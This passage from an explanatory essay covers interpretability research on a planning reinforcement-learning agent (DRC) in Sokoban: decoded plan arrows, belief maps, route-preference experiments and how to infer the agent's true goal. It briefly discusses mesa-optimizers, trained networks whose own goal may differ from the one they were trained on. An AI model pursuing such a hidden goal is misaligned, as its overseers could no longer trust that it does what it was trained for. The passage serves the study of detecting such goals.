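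This argument is sound for a single value, but their conclusion that no method applied after training can provide such explanations is too broad. Someone with the whole table of values and the rules of the game could often trace the agent's best actions forward, although that would show its likely future rather than the expectations it formed in training. A network's activations can also contain much more than its value estimate. Researchers decoded DRC's plans after ordinary training, which the proof does not rule out.

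Belief maps are also hard to scale. The taxi game has 500 situations and six actions, or 3,000 combinations, and a full table needs 9 million entries. For larger problems, a second neural network can learn the maps, but they are then no longer guaranteed to match the values.

### Why the agent wants the box there

An arrow from a box to a target is better evidence of intent than a bright patch, because it specifies an outcome. In several levels, Bush and colleagues also added a wall across the planned path after the agent's first step, which helps separate the outcome from the route. The arrows soon formed a different path to the same target, as expected if the plan was to get the box there rather than to follow particular squares. When they instead removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

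The arrows show a route that the network has computed, but the agent may not intend to follow it or be able to. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from some boards, so that nothing could push the boxes. The network still produced paths from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels the paths later disappeared.

Belief maps have a different problem, because they include everything the agent expects, whether or not it wants it. In the example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and expects Alice's car to be destroyed too. A belief map would include both outcomes. Showing only the situations that bring reward would remove some side effects, but it would also remove unrewarded steps that the agent intends as means, such as fetching a key.

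Even a correctly drawn plan can suggest the wrong reason for a choice. DRC usually takes the shortest route and loses points for every step, so it seems to prefer short routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* tested this by putting two partly finished plans in the network's memory, one for a 13-square route and one for a 7-square route. The agent chose the longer route when both plans were two squares short of the target, but it chose the shorter route when the longer plan had three squares left and the shorter plan had two. The network seems to favour whichever plan connects first and most strongly. In ordinary play that is usually the shortest, because paths grow only a few squares at a time.

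In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they want to be able to tell whether a network is an optimizer and "what its true goal is". They call DRC a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one it was trained on. The experiment with the two routes supports part of this, since the network ranks routes differently than the reward does. But it doesn't settle why the agent puts boxes on targets. The agent might value each covered target, or it might value only finishing the level and cover targets to do so.

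The arrows would look the same in both cases. A researcher could try levels in which one box is stuck in a corner, so the agent can cover three targets but can't finish. An agent that valued only finishing would have no reason to push the other three boxes. The researcher would have to watch whether the agent actually pushed them, since the network produces paths even when there is no agent on the board.
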